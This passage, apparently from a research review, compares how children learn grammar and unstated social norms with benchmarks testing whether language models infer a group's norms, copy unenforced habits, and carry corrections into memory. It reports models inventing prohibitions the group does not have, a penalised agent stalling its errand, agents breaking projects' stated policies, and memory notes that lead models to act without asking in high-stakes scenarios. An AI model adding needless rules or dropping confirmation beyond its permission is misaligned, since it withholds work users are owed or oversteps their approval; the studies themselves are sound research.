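Critics reply that adults also rephrase correct sentences. If adults rephrase 40% of sentences with errors and 20% of those without, each rephrasing favors an error by only 2 to 1, and each reply without one favors a correct sentence by 4 to 3. A child who began undecided, and considered only whether the adult had rephrased the sentence, would have to repeat the same error about 45 times on average to become 99% sure it was an error.

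This calculation understates what children can learn, because it leaves out the words in the reply. But recordings cannot show how much reformulations contribute. As children get older, they make fewer errors and adults reformulate less. The reformulations could be causing the improvement, or adults could have less to reformulate. Recordings of a child repeating "went" right after a parent says it also do not show that the child will say it next week. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching children invented verbs and giving reformulations to only some of the children.

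Children could also stop saying "goed" without anyone responding to their errors. Suppose a child thinks "went" and "goed" are both acceptable, and expects adults who accept both to say "goed" one time in ten. The chance of hearing "went" 50 times in a row would then be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If "went" is the only acceptable form, the chance is 100%. By the same reasoning as in the size principle, fifty examples of "went" therefore favor its being the only acceptable form by 194 to 1.

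Brian's errors lasted much longer than this calculation suggests. He may have needed more evidence than an ideal learner, or he may have known that "went" was right but failed to retrieve it while speaking. In the second case, he would have inferred the rule but failed to follow it, and more correction of the usual kind might have done little to speed his recovery.

### Where grammar stops being a guide to norms

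Hearing "went" is useful because it appears exactly where the child would have said "goed". A learner can get similar evidence about a norm by seeing what other people do where the learner would have applied the rule. A child who thinks nobody may ever run indoors could revise this after watching a class run around a gym. The assistant that wrongly leaves every client off its emails could likewise learn from colleagues' emails that copy Brook, if it can see them.

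When a child infers a prohibition that is too broad, the error also tends to go unnoticed. If a child says "goed", a parent can hear the error and respond. But a child who wrongly thinks that running is forbidden in gyms just doesn't run, and may look well behaved. Adults have less reason to comment, and the child never discovers that running would have been fine.

Approval can fill some of that gap. In Hart and Risley's study, the professional families gave 32 encouragements and five prohibitions an hour, compared with five encouragements and 11 prohibitions in the families on welfare. An encouragement shows a child that something is allowed, but only if the child has already tried it.

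Grammar also has few of the sanctions that define a norm. A parent who understands "goed" can carry on with the conversation, but has to stop if the child bites someone. Bartsch (2020), in *Children's everyday moral conversation speaks to the emergence of obligation*, suggests using records of moral talk alongside experiments. For conventions, the most useful record would follow individual rules over several years, noting each correction, each example the child saw and each time the child applied the rule too widely. Verb research comes close to this because every past tense the child says appears in the transcript, whereas silent obedience to a norm does not.

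## Experiments on language models that must infer a group's norm

Researchers can decide exactly what a language model is given during an experiment, which nobody can do for a child at home, but they don't have that control over the text the model was already trained on.

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested models on familiar norms. In one scene, someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. A helper should pass the clean mug, unless the person is washing up. Even the strongest models were inconsistent on such questions. But a model could pass the clean mug without having learned anything about this kitchen, because almost every kitchen has that rule.

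Tests of inference therefore use arbitrary rules, or rules that go against an assistant's usual manners. But an arbitrary rule serves no purpose, so the learner can't use its knowledge of what rules are usually for. Scores on arbitrary rules may understate how well a model would learn a sensible office rule from the same evidence.

### An early attempt with GPT-4

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The simulated players shared an unstated policy, such as making selfish offers. OpenAI's GPT-4 started with an unrelated policy and, after each round of games, used the record of that round to rewrite its policy in words.

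After one revision, GPT-4's offers closely matched the group's. When 80% of the players were selfish and 20% altruistic, GPT-4 ended up with a selfish policy in about 80% of the runs.

GPT-4's learned policy did not carry over well to a new resource. After learning to be selfish with dollars, GPT-4 stayed selfish with dollars, but when it had to divide grams of medicine, its offers moved back toward the altruistic policy the researchers had given it as a starting point. If the group's policy covers everything the group divides, as Fränken and colleagues intended, GPT-4 generalized too little, though a person might also hesitate to hoard medicine. GPT-4 also learned more slowly when altruistic players were rude, and had not fully matched their offers after five rounds.

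The simulated players always followed their policy and could object to an offer only by refusing it. Selfishness and altruism are also so familiar that GPT-4 only had to identify which one the players were showing.

### Fifty arbitrary norms

In NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the norms are arbitrary and every violation brings a public penalty. The newcomer moves around a grid, one square at a time, among five to nine other agents controlled by simple planning programs. Each agent wears orange, green or blue, and some norms depend on the color. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The 50 norms fall into four families.

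| Family | Norms | What they restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where agents may go | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may act | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | How agents queue | The queue zigzags away from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared space or seat | Orange agents sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

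An agent can break the norm, but a red X then marks that agent for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation, as many as it earns for the whole errand.

Learning lasts 200 steps and always takes place in the café. The prompt tells the model that the group follows a norm and that its goal is to infer that norm. At every step, the model chooses a move, writes its best guess at the norm and states its confidence. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the model can also see others being penalized.

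The model then uses its last guess, which it can no longer change, on three new errands in the café and three in a different layout, such as a library or a bank. The shortest route in each errand breaks the norm, so a planning program that ignored the norm scored zero. The main measure is joint success, the share of errands the model finishes without breaking the norm.

| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new layout |
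|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

The two strongest models lost only three or four points in an unfamiliar layout, so what they had learned did not apply only to the café. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rose most for queues, by 71 points, compared with 31 points for access norms. It could join a zigzag queue when told about the zigzag but seldom inferred the shape. Claude Opus 5 did much better with queues and worse with allocation, so queues are not the hardest norms for every model. Only GPT-5.6 Sol took the test with the norm stated, so it is unclear how much of the other models' shortfall comes from failing to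 infer the norm.

Li and colleagues also report a human score of 88%, which counts only the best participant's result on each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If every participant had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.59⁴). The human score shows that people can solve the tasks, as it was meant to, but not that a typical person would beat Claude Opus 5.

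Learning from penalties alone worked badly. Li and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement-learning programs, which adjust their actions to earn more reward, for a million steps on each norm. In the café, the two designs had joint success rates of 8.0% and 12.7%. The weaker of the two finished every errand when there were no penalties for violations and collisions, but with penalties its task score fell to 10.7% and it spent more than half of its steps waiting. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it stopped copying anyone on emails to avoid the manager's complaints.

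### Learning from one's own violations and from other people's

The strongest models' guesses about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the right answer, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being penalized. The guesses improved most after a model broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent penalized, and hardly at all after it watched others follow the norm.

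In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept this conclusion. It changed the conclusion only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

NormGym penalizes every violation, so a single unpunished move refuted that belief. Even if the model had assumed that the group punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 violations all going unpunished would have been 0.9^173, or about 1 in 80 million.

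Even an ideal learner would show some of the difference between learning from its own violations and learning from other agents'. A newcomer that acts on its best guess is penalized only where the guess is wrong, so it learns something new from each penalty, while a penalty to another agent often only confirms what it already thought.

The design of the test may widen the difference. The model's memory recorded its own penalties in words and kept up to five of them after they had dropped out of the ten-step record. Other agents' penalties appeared only as a red X in that step's image. If the model didn't mention the X in its reasoning, it had no later record of it. Logging everyone's penalties the same way would make the comparison fairer.

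Neither point does much to explain the run with 173 contrary moves, because the model received the other agents' positions in words at every step. It seems not to have checked its belief against this information. Most human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on others and on their own violations, though such reports are not always accurate.

Most of the three-year-olds in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments inferred a norm from watching one adult act confidently, without seeing anyone punished. Their task was much easier than the newcomer's in NormGym, because the adult performed a single conspicuous action, whereas the newcomer has to work out which feature of many agents' movements matters. But an assistant that learns mainly from its own violations has to break each norm at least once, which is unacceptable for a rule about what clients may see, though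 perhaps tolerable for the format of a report.

### Rules that the group does not have

A model can succeed in NormGym even when many of the rules it states aren't part of the norm. Li and colleagues split each model's final guess into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, often stated four or more rules for a single norm. About 43% of its rules were neither stated nor implied by the norm, and another 29% repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described how the queue bent to the left, but also made up an exit route and several no-go areas. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models tested.

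These extra rules lower a model's joint success only if they stop it from finishing the errand. Similarly, a child who wrongly thinks that running is forbidden in gyms can avoid running there without anyone noticing the mistake. An employer might eventually notice an assistant's invented prohibitions, because the assistant will leave useful things undone. Invented rules can also come from copying what others happen to do. Wynn and colleagues saw models copy such habits in simulated communities, although GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignored an irrelevant habit in a small follow-up test.

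### Training a model to infer norms

Li and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They fine-tuned it on 33 of the norms with several kinds of exercise and tested it on the other 17.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after training | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the group's norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
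| Judge whether another agent's move is a violation | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model had a joint success of zero. Training clearly improved performance on the exercises, but little of this carried over to learning a new norm from experience. The best result amounts to 7 successes in 51 errands, three for each of 17 norms. Some of that gain may come from handling errands better, since the model's task score also rose from 23.5% to 44.1%.

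The training did not fix the main weakness. The models still hardly changed their guesses in response to what other agents did, even when the training had included practice in judging other agents' moves. A much larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

### Group chats with an unstated norm

NormGym tells the model that there is a norm to find. New colleagues rarely get such a hint, and a second benchmark shows how much it can matter.

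In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) used a language model to help write 38 group chats, 22 of them set in a workplace. In each chat, people follow a local norm that nobody mentions. In one group, people name a concrete risk before agreeing to any plan. In another, they admit to having made a similar mistake before correcting someone. The norm appears in two or three of about 27 messages, and the last message invites a reply that will either follow the norm or break it. The model being tested writes that reply as a member of the group.

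These norms are less arbitrary than NormGym's, so the researchers guarded against recall differently. They showed Gemini 3 Pro the final message without demonstrations of the norm, and dropped the chat if its reply already complied. A model that relies only on ordinary politeness should therefore tend to fail on the remaining chats.

Each model answered every chat three times and passed it if at least two replies followed the norm. By default, models passed 33.2% of the chats on average. Adding to the prompt that the conversation might contain a repeated local pattern or norm raised the average to 46.1%.

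| Model | Default | Told that a norm might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for most of the improvement. They passed about three quarters of the chats they had previously failed and failed none they had previously passed. The other six models rose only from about 30% to 34% on average, and GPT-5.5's gain was a single chat. Qwen2.5-72B's result deserves little weight because its published counts, two chats gained and seven lost, are inconsistent with its unchanged score.

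### What the hint implies

The hint did not name a norm or point to a particular message. Two other prompts, which asked models to answer only the last message or to fit the group's tone and habits, made no difference on average. So for the two models that gained most, the chat usually contained enough evidence to infer the norm, and without the hint they failed because they did not look for one or did not think it applied to them. When Winiarek and colleagues explicitly told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses, scores could come close to the maximum.

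In Bayesian terms, the hint raises the prior probability that a norm exists. Three-year-olds seem to start with a high prior, whereas these models seem to start with a low one, at least in group chats.

A low prior may be reasonable. Nobody in the chats enforces the norm, so two or three similar messages could be a coincidence or a habit. A model may also recognize the pattern but choose not to follow it, particularly when the group answers bad news with sarcasm. In that case, the hint acts more as permission to join in than as information about the norm. The scores depend only on the reply, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

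Every chat also contained a norm, so a model would not have scored worse for treating any repeated habit as binding. Adding chats with harmless coincidences and no norm would show whether the hint also makes models infer norms that don't exist.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result warrants particular caution because Gemini models both screened the chats and judged the replies. The screening removed chats that a Gemini model handled well by default, which may have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's starting score and left it more room to improve. The judge may also have favored replies that resembled its own.

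Winiarek and colleagues checked the judging in two ways. Human labels agreed with the judge on 85 of 100 replies, and in most of the disagreements the judge had been too strict. Rescoring everything with Claude Opus 4.8 left the main pattern unchanged. A judge's bias toward its own model family also would not easily explain Claude Fable 5's large gain, because the judge was a Gemini model. The screening problem remains, however. Gemini's gain of 47 points is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 32 to 63, because it is based on only 38 chats.

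### Disapproval in a live chat

The chats in LoSoNA end with the model's reply, so nobody can object to it. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same research group, lets the conversation continue. It put six models into 1,000 short chats each, with a language model playing the other members. The tested model was not told that the group had a norm. When it broke the norm, the others might call it out, mock it, react with a pointed emoji or ignore the message.

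Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns after 84.3% of sanctions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%, compared with 58% to 72% for the other four models. Models backed down more often after direct callouts (80.4%) than after mocking imitation (61.4%). But backing down could consist only of an apology, and a model can apologize without knowing what it did wrong, so these rates are better evidence that models notice disapproval than that they infer the norm behind it.

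Jacniacki and Bilski also counted how often others had demonstrated the norm before the subject first broke it. The two strongest models tended to commit fewer later violations when there had been more demonstrations (rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.24), while the other four showed no clear relationship. This seems to conflict with NormGym, where even strong models learned almost nothing from watching others comply.

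The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers did not control the number of demonstrations. A model that already tends to follow a norm will tend to violate it for the first time late, after many demonstrations, and commit few violations afterward, whether or not it learned anything from the demonstrations. The same bias should affect the weaker models' results, though, so the strongest models may have learned something from the examples. The results may also differ because ordinary conversation is much closer to language models' training data than movements on a grid are.

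SCENE tests norms in opposing pairs, which shows how much a model's default behavior contributes to its compliance. Across the six models, compliance was 99.3% when the group expected informal address and only 64.3% when it expected formal address. If the test had included only informal groups, all six models would have appeared to learn the norm quickly.

### Real communities and workplaces

Real groups follow their norms less consistently than invented ones. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict which comments 15 Reddit communities had upvoted most. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a highly rated comment above a lower-rated one, so guessing scores 0.50. Three labeled examples from the community raised GPT-4o's score from 0.58 to 0.60 and left GPT-5-mini's at 0.53. Small models trained on the communities' own comments scored 0.64 to 0.74.

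A few examples therefore helped little in this experiment. But the models are older, and a comment can be unpopular without breaking a norm. Even the best of the trained models was often wrong, which suggests that votes depend on much more than a community's standards.

No published test appears to use the unwritten norms of a real office together with the corrections its staff gave. The closest work concerns open-source software projects. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe an agent that added a feature to Jinja, a widely used programming library. The code passed all 171 functional checks, but the agent left out a required changelog entry, which was mentioned in the project's contribution guide but not in the task description.

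RepoNorm, a system built by He and colleagues, collects a project's norms before any coding begins. It reads the documentation, infers possible unwritten conventions, and searches the code for counterexamples. In Jinja, for example, several functions that reduce a list to one value treat an empty list the same way. RepoNorm's first rule covered all such functions, but two of them behaved differently, so it narrowed the rule to functions that select an item from the list.

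GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make this kind of check when it ignored 173 contrary moves. The comparison suggests that models can use other people's behavior to find a norm's scope when a procedure requires them to look for exceptions. With the collected norms available, three coding models met 32% to 45% more of the projects' contribution requirements, in relative terms, than without them. About 86% of a sample of the collected norms were correct. However, the system learned the norms from code and documents, not from corrections.

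Agents can violate norms even when those norms are written down. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, a model released in July 2026, violated 44.7% of the policies tested, which came from projects' own documentation. Models may therefore follow stated norms less well at work than GPT-5.6 Sol's 90.7% in NormGym suggests, because at work many rules apply at once and the agent may have to look them up.

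### Newer models

The strongest models in these tests of hidden norms now have successors, which no published test with sanctions appears to cover. The closest evidence concerns hidden facts about a company. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional company's records and asked questions whose answers depended on something no document stated.

One question required the agent to work out how a fictional company calculated a total in an old sales report, then apply the same method to current data. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 12 of their runs, and four other models failed in all 24 of theirs. So the newer models could recover an unstated convention from a single example. But this result comes from only one question, in a benchmark that the researchers' own company develops, and nobody in the fictional company penalizes a wrong method.

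The same two models failed every time on two other questions, which required them to notice which of several similar records the company relied on. They searched less on these than on the other questions and never declined to answer. For the question about the sales report, the models had been told that there was a method to recover, but nothing in these two questions indicated that anything was hidden. This fits the results from the group chats, where the strongest models did far better once they were told there might be a norm to find.

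## Experiments on whether models copy habits that nobody enforces

An assistant could comply with an office's norms without inferring any of them, by copying everything its colleagues do. Suppose it reads the emails of two colleagues. Both leave clients off emails until the clients sign, and one also writes every subject line in capitals. An assistant that copied both practices would seem to have learned the norm about clients, but its capitalized subject lines would suggest that it was also copying habits nobody enforces. To tell inference from copying, researchers need a community that has such habits as well as norms, and Wynn and colleagues built one.

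### A debate with a hidden entry rule

The community is two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, that discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer running on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, joins them for 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each. If the newcomer's last message followed the community's norm, the other two share their answers and reasoning. If it didn't, they reply only "No response." The newcomer gets more questions right when it can see the others' reasoning, so working out the norm should improve its score.

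The newcomer mostly watches at first. It always takes part in the final round of each question, but its chance of sitting out any earlier round falls from 100% on the first question to zero by the last.

Software can check all 48 norms. Thirty-eight adapt instructions from an existing test, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve invented words, such as beginning a message with "gramblix" or using "plok" in place of "therefore". The norms are meant to be arbitrary, but requiring at least three paragraphs is less arbitrary than requiring "plok". Newcomers followed the three-paragraph rule more often than any other (66% of the time), perhaps because models often write that way anyway.

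### Memory without a reason to look

In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates, including its own messages and the replies. It rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a separate component for norms in addition to memory.

However, this newcomer's instructions never mention norms. They encourage it to debate and to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage. A model that followed them literally might ask again more politely, but it would have little reason to try an emoji. Some of the failure may therefore come from not looking for a norm. A hint that a norm might exist helped some models a lot in the group chats, but Wynn and colleagues did not test memory together with such a hint.

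### Four components for inferring a norm

Each of the four added components uses a second model to rewrite the newcomer's draft before it goes out.

| Component | How it works | How often messages followed the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites the draft to match the patterns in past conversations, without stating a rule | 61% on average, the best of the four |
| Infer, then edit | Sums up the rule in a sentence or two, then rewrites the draft to fit | 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano, 6% with Qwen3 8B |
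| Theory of mind | Estimates what each agent believes the rule is, and uses this to revise its own guess | 20% with Qwen3 8B on a sample of six norms, where infer-then-edit reached 2% |
| Contrastive | Compares the other agents' messages with newcomer messages that got no response | Very often for some norms, never for many others |

Results depended heavily on the model. Across the components, Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. More elaborate social reasoning made little difference. When the theory-of-mind component also estimated what the others thought of the newcomer, its score rose only from 20.0% to 21.1%, and it took 40% more model calls.

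Some of the failures probably had little to do with inference. Models complied 61% of the time when a norm required inserting a symbol or phrase, but only 17% of the time when it required an exact count. A model can infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Other results are hard to explain if the model had inferred a general rule. With Qwen3 8B, the direct-edit component began messages with the required word 62% of the time when the word was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax", although the norms were otherwise identical.

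The contrastive component was also at a disadvantage because its editing instructions require plain text with no special characters, while a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. Despite this instruction, it included a required star symbol 79% of the time with Qwen3 8B. It never included a required star emoji.

The most successful component complied with these norms by imitating the other agents, without stating a rule. Such imitation would probably also pick up anything else those agents happened to do.

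### Copying the habits along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual agents quirks from the same list, such as always including a star. The quirks had no effect on whether anyone replied. In principle, the quirks are easy to tell apart from the norm, because both established agents always follow the norm, so anything that only one of them does can't be part of it.

The components mostly failed to distinguish norms from habits. Those that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The second finding is less striking because copying any one of several quirks counted. If a newcomer independently copied each of three quirks in 40% of its messages, 78% of the messages would contain at least one (1 − 0.6³). Some correlation between following the norm and copying quirks is also expected, since a component that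 barely changes the draft will do little of either. Still, a component that could tell norms from habits would have followed the norm often and copied few quirks.

Copying a quirk can also be a sensible precaution. When it is unclear which symbol is required, including them all is the safer choice, because adding a star takes almost no effort and a newcomer that omits the required symbol loses the others' help.

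But the rules that some components wrote down suggest that the models mistook quirks for norms and were not just being careful. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, and the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind component's rules required all four in every response. They also gave each a made-up use, with the lightning symbol marking paragraphs, the star marking secondary points in lists, and the two words serving as tags. In another community, where the norm was to include a star, the contrastive component's rules omitted the star and made "velmish" compulsory. Components that described the true norm more accurately did not copy the quirks any less.

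The contrastive and theory-of-mind components copied quirks somewhat less than infer-then-edit did. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the two components' attention to sanctions. For the contrastive component, the ban on special characters may also have reduced copying by suppressing quirks made of symbols.

The components' design probably encouraged copying. The direct-edit instructions ask the model to match the patterns in the transcripts, so a model that copies quirks is following instructions. Infer-then-edit learns only from messages that follow the norm, so it has no violations to compare with them. The theory-of-mind component receives the other agents' messages without their names, although knowing who does what is the best clue that something is a personal habit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these systems confuse habits with norms, but weaker evidence that the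 underlying models can't distinguish them.

### When copying takes up the whole answer

Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded quirks, so that a newcomer that copied one could run out of words before it answered the question or followed the norm. The quirks included opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, writing a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z, and setting out at least twelve numbered steps before answering. Both the newcomer and its component were told about the limit.

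Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of component and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the components, lost more than half of its accuracy and norm-following in every component where it was used. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models had been copying indiscriminately from the start and continued even when it hurt their performance.

Wynn and colleagues' explanation may be right, but they inferred the copying from the falling scores and did not report how often models copied the costly quirks. A norm that consists of one emoji is also harder to spot among sonnets and timelines. Norm-following could therefore have fallen even if the newcomer had copied nothing, and accuracy would then have fallen too, because the others would have stopped sharing their reasoning. The scores fell most for the combinations that had copied most in the earlier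 test, which fits this explanation. But those combinations had also tended to follow the norm best, so their scores had further to fall.

Some of these quirks may also have been useful. Six of the ten are ways of laying out an argument, such as bullet points, labeled sections or numbered steps, and a model might adopt one because it looks like a good way to answer a difficult question.

A model that wrote the sonnet may still have judged the trade-off correctly. If it believed that the sonnet was compulsory, using half its words on one could be worthwhile to get the others' help. Its mistake would then be that belief, and making the sonnet take up more of its words would not necessarily correct it.

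### Whether children are more selective

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who copy less when copying has bad consequences. They cite an experiment by Keupp and others in which copying made the experimenter lose a valuable item. The children may have held back out of consideration for the experimenter, whereas the newcomer in the debate harmed only itself.

Children can be much less careful about what they copy when they are the ones who lose by it. In *Children's distinct drive to reproduce costly rituals*, Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023) gave 93 four- to six-year-olds one minute to drop tokens into a tube, with a sticker for each of four lines the tokens reached. Some children first watched an adult lay out tokens on the floor in three identical diamonds, alternating black and white and naming each color, before putting any in the tube. Others watched an adult put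 tokens straight into the tube very slowly. Both adults ran out of time after winning one sticker. A third group saw no demonstration.

| What the child saw first | Demonstrated actions copied | Stickers won in three turns, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens laid out in patterns | 57% | 5.9 |
| Tokens put in slowly | 32% | 10.1 |
| No demonstration | – | 10.4 |

Children who saw the patterns won over 40% fewer stickers than those who saw no demonstration. Nobody had told them that the patterns were required, and the rules of the game were clear without the patterns. So these children were also copying a habit that nobody enforced, and copying it lost them stickers.

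The children copied selectively, though. They reproduced much of the repetitive, ceremonial procedure, but children who saw the slow method rarely slowed down themselves. Copying of the patterns also fell from 66% of the actions on the first turn to 48% on the third, as the children won more stickers. But Zhao and colleagues had no group that could copy the patterns without giving anything up, so the experiment doesn't show how much having to give something up held children back.

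More copying does not always mean less understanding either. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites research in which adults copied irrelevant tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers did, though adults presumably understand both tools and norms better.

Wynn and colleagues did not test children, and the existing experiments with children differ from the debate in almost every respect. Children watched physical actions that they could often see were useless, and nobody excluded them for mistakes, so it is too early to say that children are selective and models are not. A fairer comparison would vary the same cue for both, such as how many people or agents perform the action, which Hoehl and colleagues list among the influences on children's copying. If models copied a quirk just as often when only one agent had it as when both did, that would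 be a clear difference from children.

### A stronger model in NormGym

Li and colleagues ran a small test of the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model did much better. They took eight norms on which it had already achieved perfect joint success and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. If the norm concerned how or when agents could move, the others also left by the same door. If it concerned access to places or sharing doors, seats and space, they also paused after every move.

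GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the group's norm. Its score fell on the other two, which both forbade agents to leave by a particular door. When the bottom door was forbidden, the habit misled the model, which took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way and missed the rule about the door. Chance may account for some of the decline, because the original scores were perfect and a second run could only match or lower them.

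The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wynn and colleagues counted copied quirks, while Li and colleagues counted errands that the model finished without a violation. A newcomer that paused after every move would take about twice as long, but it could still finish many errands within the 100-step limit and get full marks. Li and colleagues do not report how often GPT-5.6 Sol paused. The rules it stated mostly left out the habit, which is better evidence than its score that it was not simply copying.

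The difference in model strength is an obvious explanation for the rest, since GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models that rewrote messages in the debate. Within the debate, however, better norm-following went with more copying, so a somewhat stronger model may only be better at copying. GPT-5.6 Sol could be strong enough that this no longer holds, but a test of one model on eight norms can't establish that.

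The sanctions were also much clearer in NormGym, where the red X follows a single move and the instructions explain what it means. If the newcomer moves twice in a row and no X appears, it has good evidence that pausing isn't required. In the debate, "No response." applies to a whole message, which could have broken the norm in dozens of ways. For an assistant, a correction such as "Don't copy the client on this" is closer to the red X, while a colleague who just stops replying is closer to "No response."

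A newcomer that copies everything may not discover its mistake, like the child who never runs in the gym. If its messages always contain the lightning symbol, the star and "velmish", the other agents will always answer. To learn that the lightning symbol alone is enough, it would have to leave something out and risk being ignored. It could instead notice that one of the other agents never uses the star, but GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly at learning from other agents' behavior elsewhere in NormGym.

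The choice of norms probably also made the NormGym test easier. The model had already inferred these eight rules and followed them every time, so it had little need for another explanation of the group's behavior. A model should be most likely to copy an irrelevant habit when the real norm is hard to infer, but Li and colleagues did not test such a habit with the other 42 norms. None of the eight concerned queues, where GPT-5.6 Sol had its lowest scores. The test was harder than the debate in one respect, because every other agent shared the habit, which made it look more like a norm than one agent's quirk would.

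Running GPT-5.6 Sol or a newer model in the debate and counting the quirks it copied would show how much model strength matters. Another experiment would show how much the clarity of the sanction matters, by telling the model in one run only that its message had been ignored, and in a second run which part of the message was at fault.

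## Experiments on corrections carried forward in memory

An assistant that understands a correction must also remember it in later sessions, and a memory note such as "don't copy clients" can leave out the conditions under which the correction applied.

*The Memory Trap* reports the most thorough experiments on this. Liang and colleagues had language models write notes during harmless tasks, loaded the notes into new sessions, and counted how often the models then did something unsafe or unreliable. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and, in less detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

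### Where the scope gets lost

Liang and colleagues use *S* for the situations where a learned behavior is warranted and *N* for the situations that a memory note covers as written. The note is too broad if it covers a situation outside *S* (*N* \ *S* ≠ ∅). They call this write-time overgeneralization.

Suppose the assistant then acts on the note in a situation *x* where it shouldn't. If *x* is in *N*, the note was too broad. Otherwise, the assistant applied the note beyond its wording, which Liang and colleagues call read-time overgeneralization. For example, if the office leaves clients off emails only until they sign, the note "don't copy clients" is too broad because it covers Brook, who has signed. If the note had included the condition and the assistant had still left Brook off, the error would have come from how the assistant read the note.

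In their minimal example, acting without asking is right in one context, *c*₀, and harmful in all others. A full note records (act, *c*₀), while a note that keeps only the gist records (act, ·), with the context left blank. An assistant that follows its notes exactly does no harm with the full note. With the gist, it acts harmfully at a rate of P(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the probability that a later task falls outside the original context. If three in ten later tasks fall outside it, the assistant does harm in those three, even though the remembered action is still right where the user approved it.

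A raw transcript of the earlier session adds nothing to what happened, so Liang and colleagues set *N* = *S* for transcripts and count every resulting error as a read-time error. This assumes that the history determines *S*. Two corrections about Arden's prices fit at least six rules, and even a complete record of them would not show which rule the manager had in mind. Liang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing later tasks very different from the original one.

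### Permission to stop asking

In the main study, a user asks for one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the model asks for confirmation, the user objects in one of six ways, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The objection is a correction because it marks the model's question as unwanted. The model then finishes the chore and writes a note. Pairing each chore with each objection gives 120 sessions per model.

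Liang and colleagues then loaded these notes into 300 simulated high-stakes scenarios. In 200 of them, looking into the request revealed a reason to go back to the user. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. A model rated the stakes from one to ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later scenarios a median of 9.

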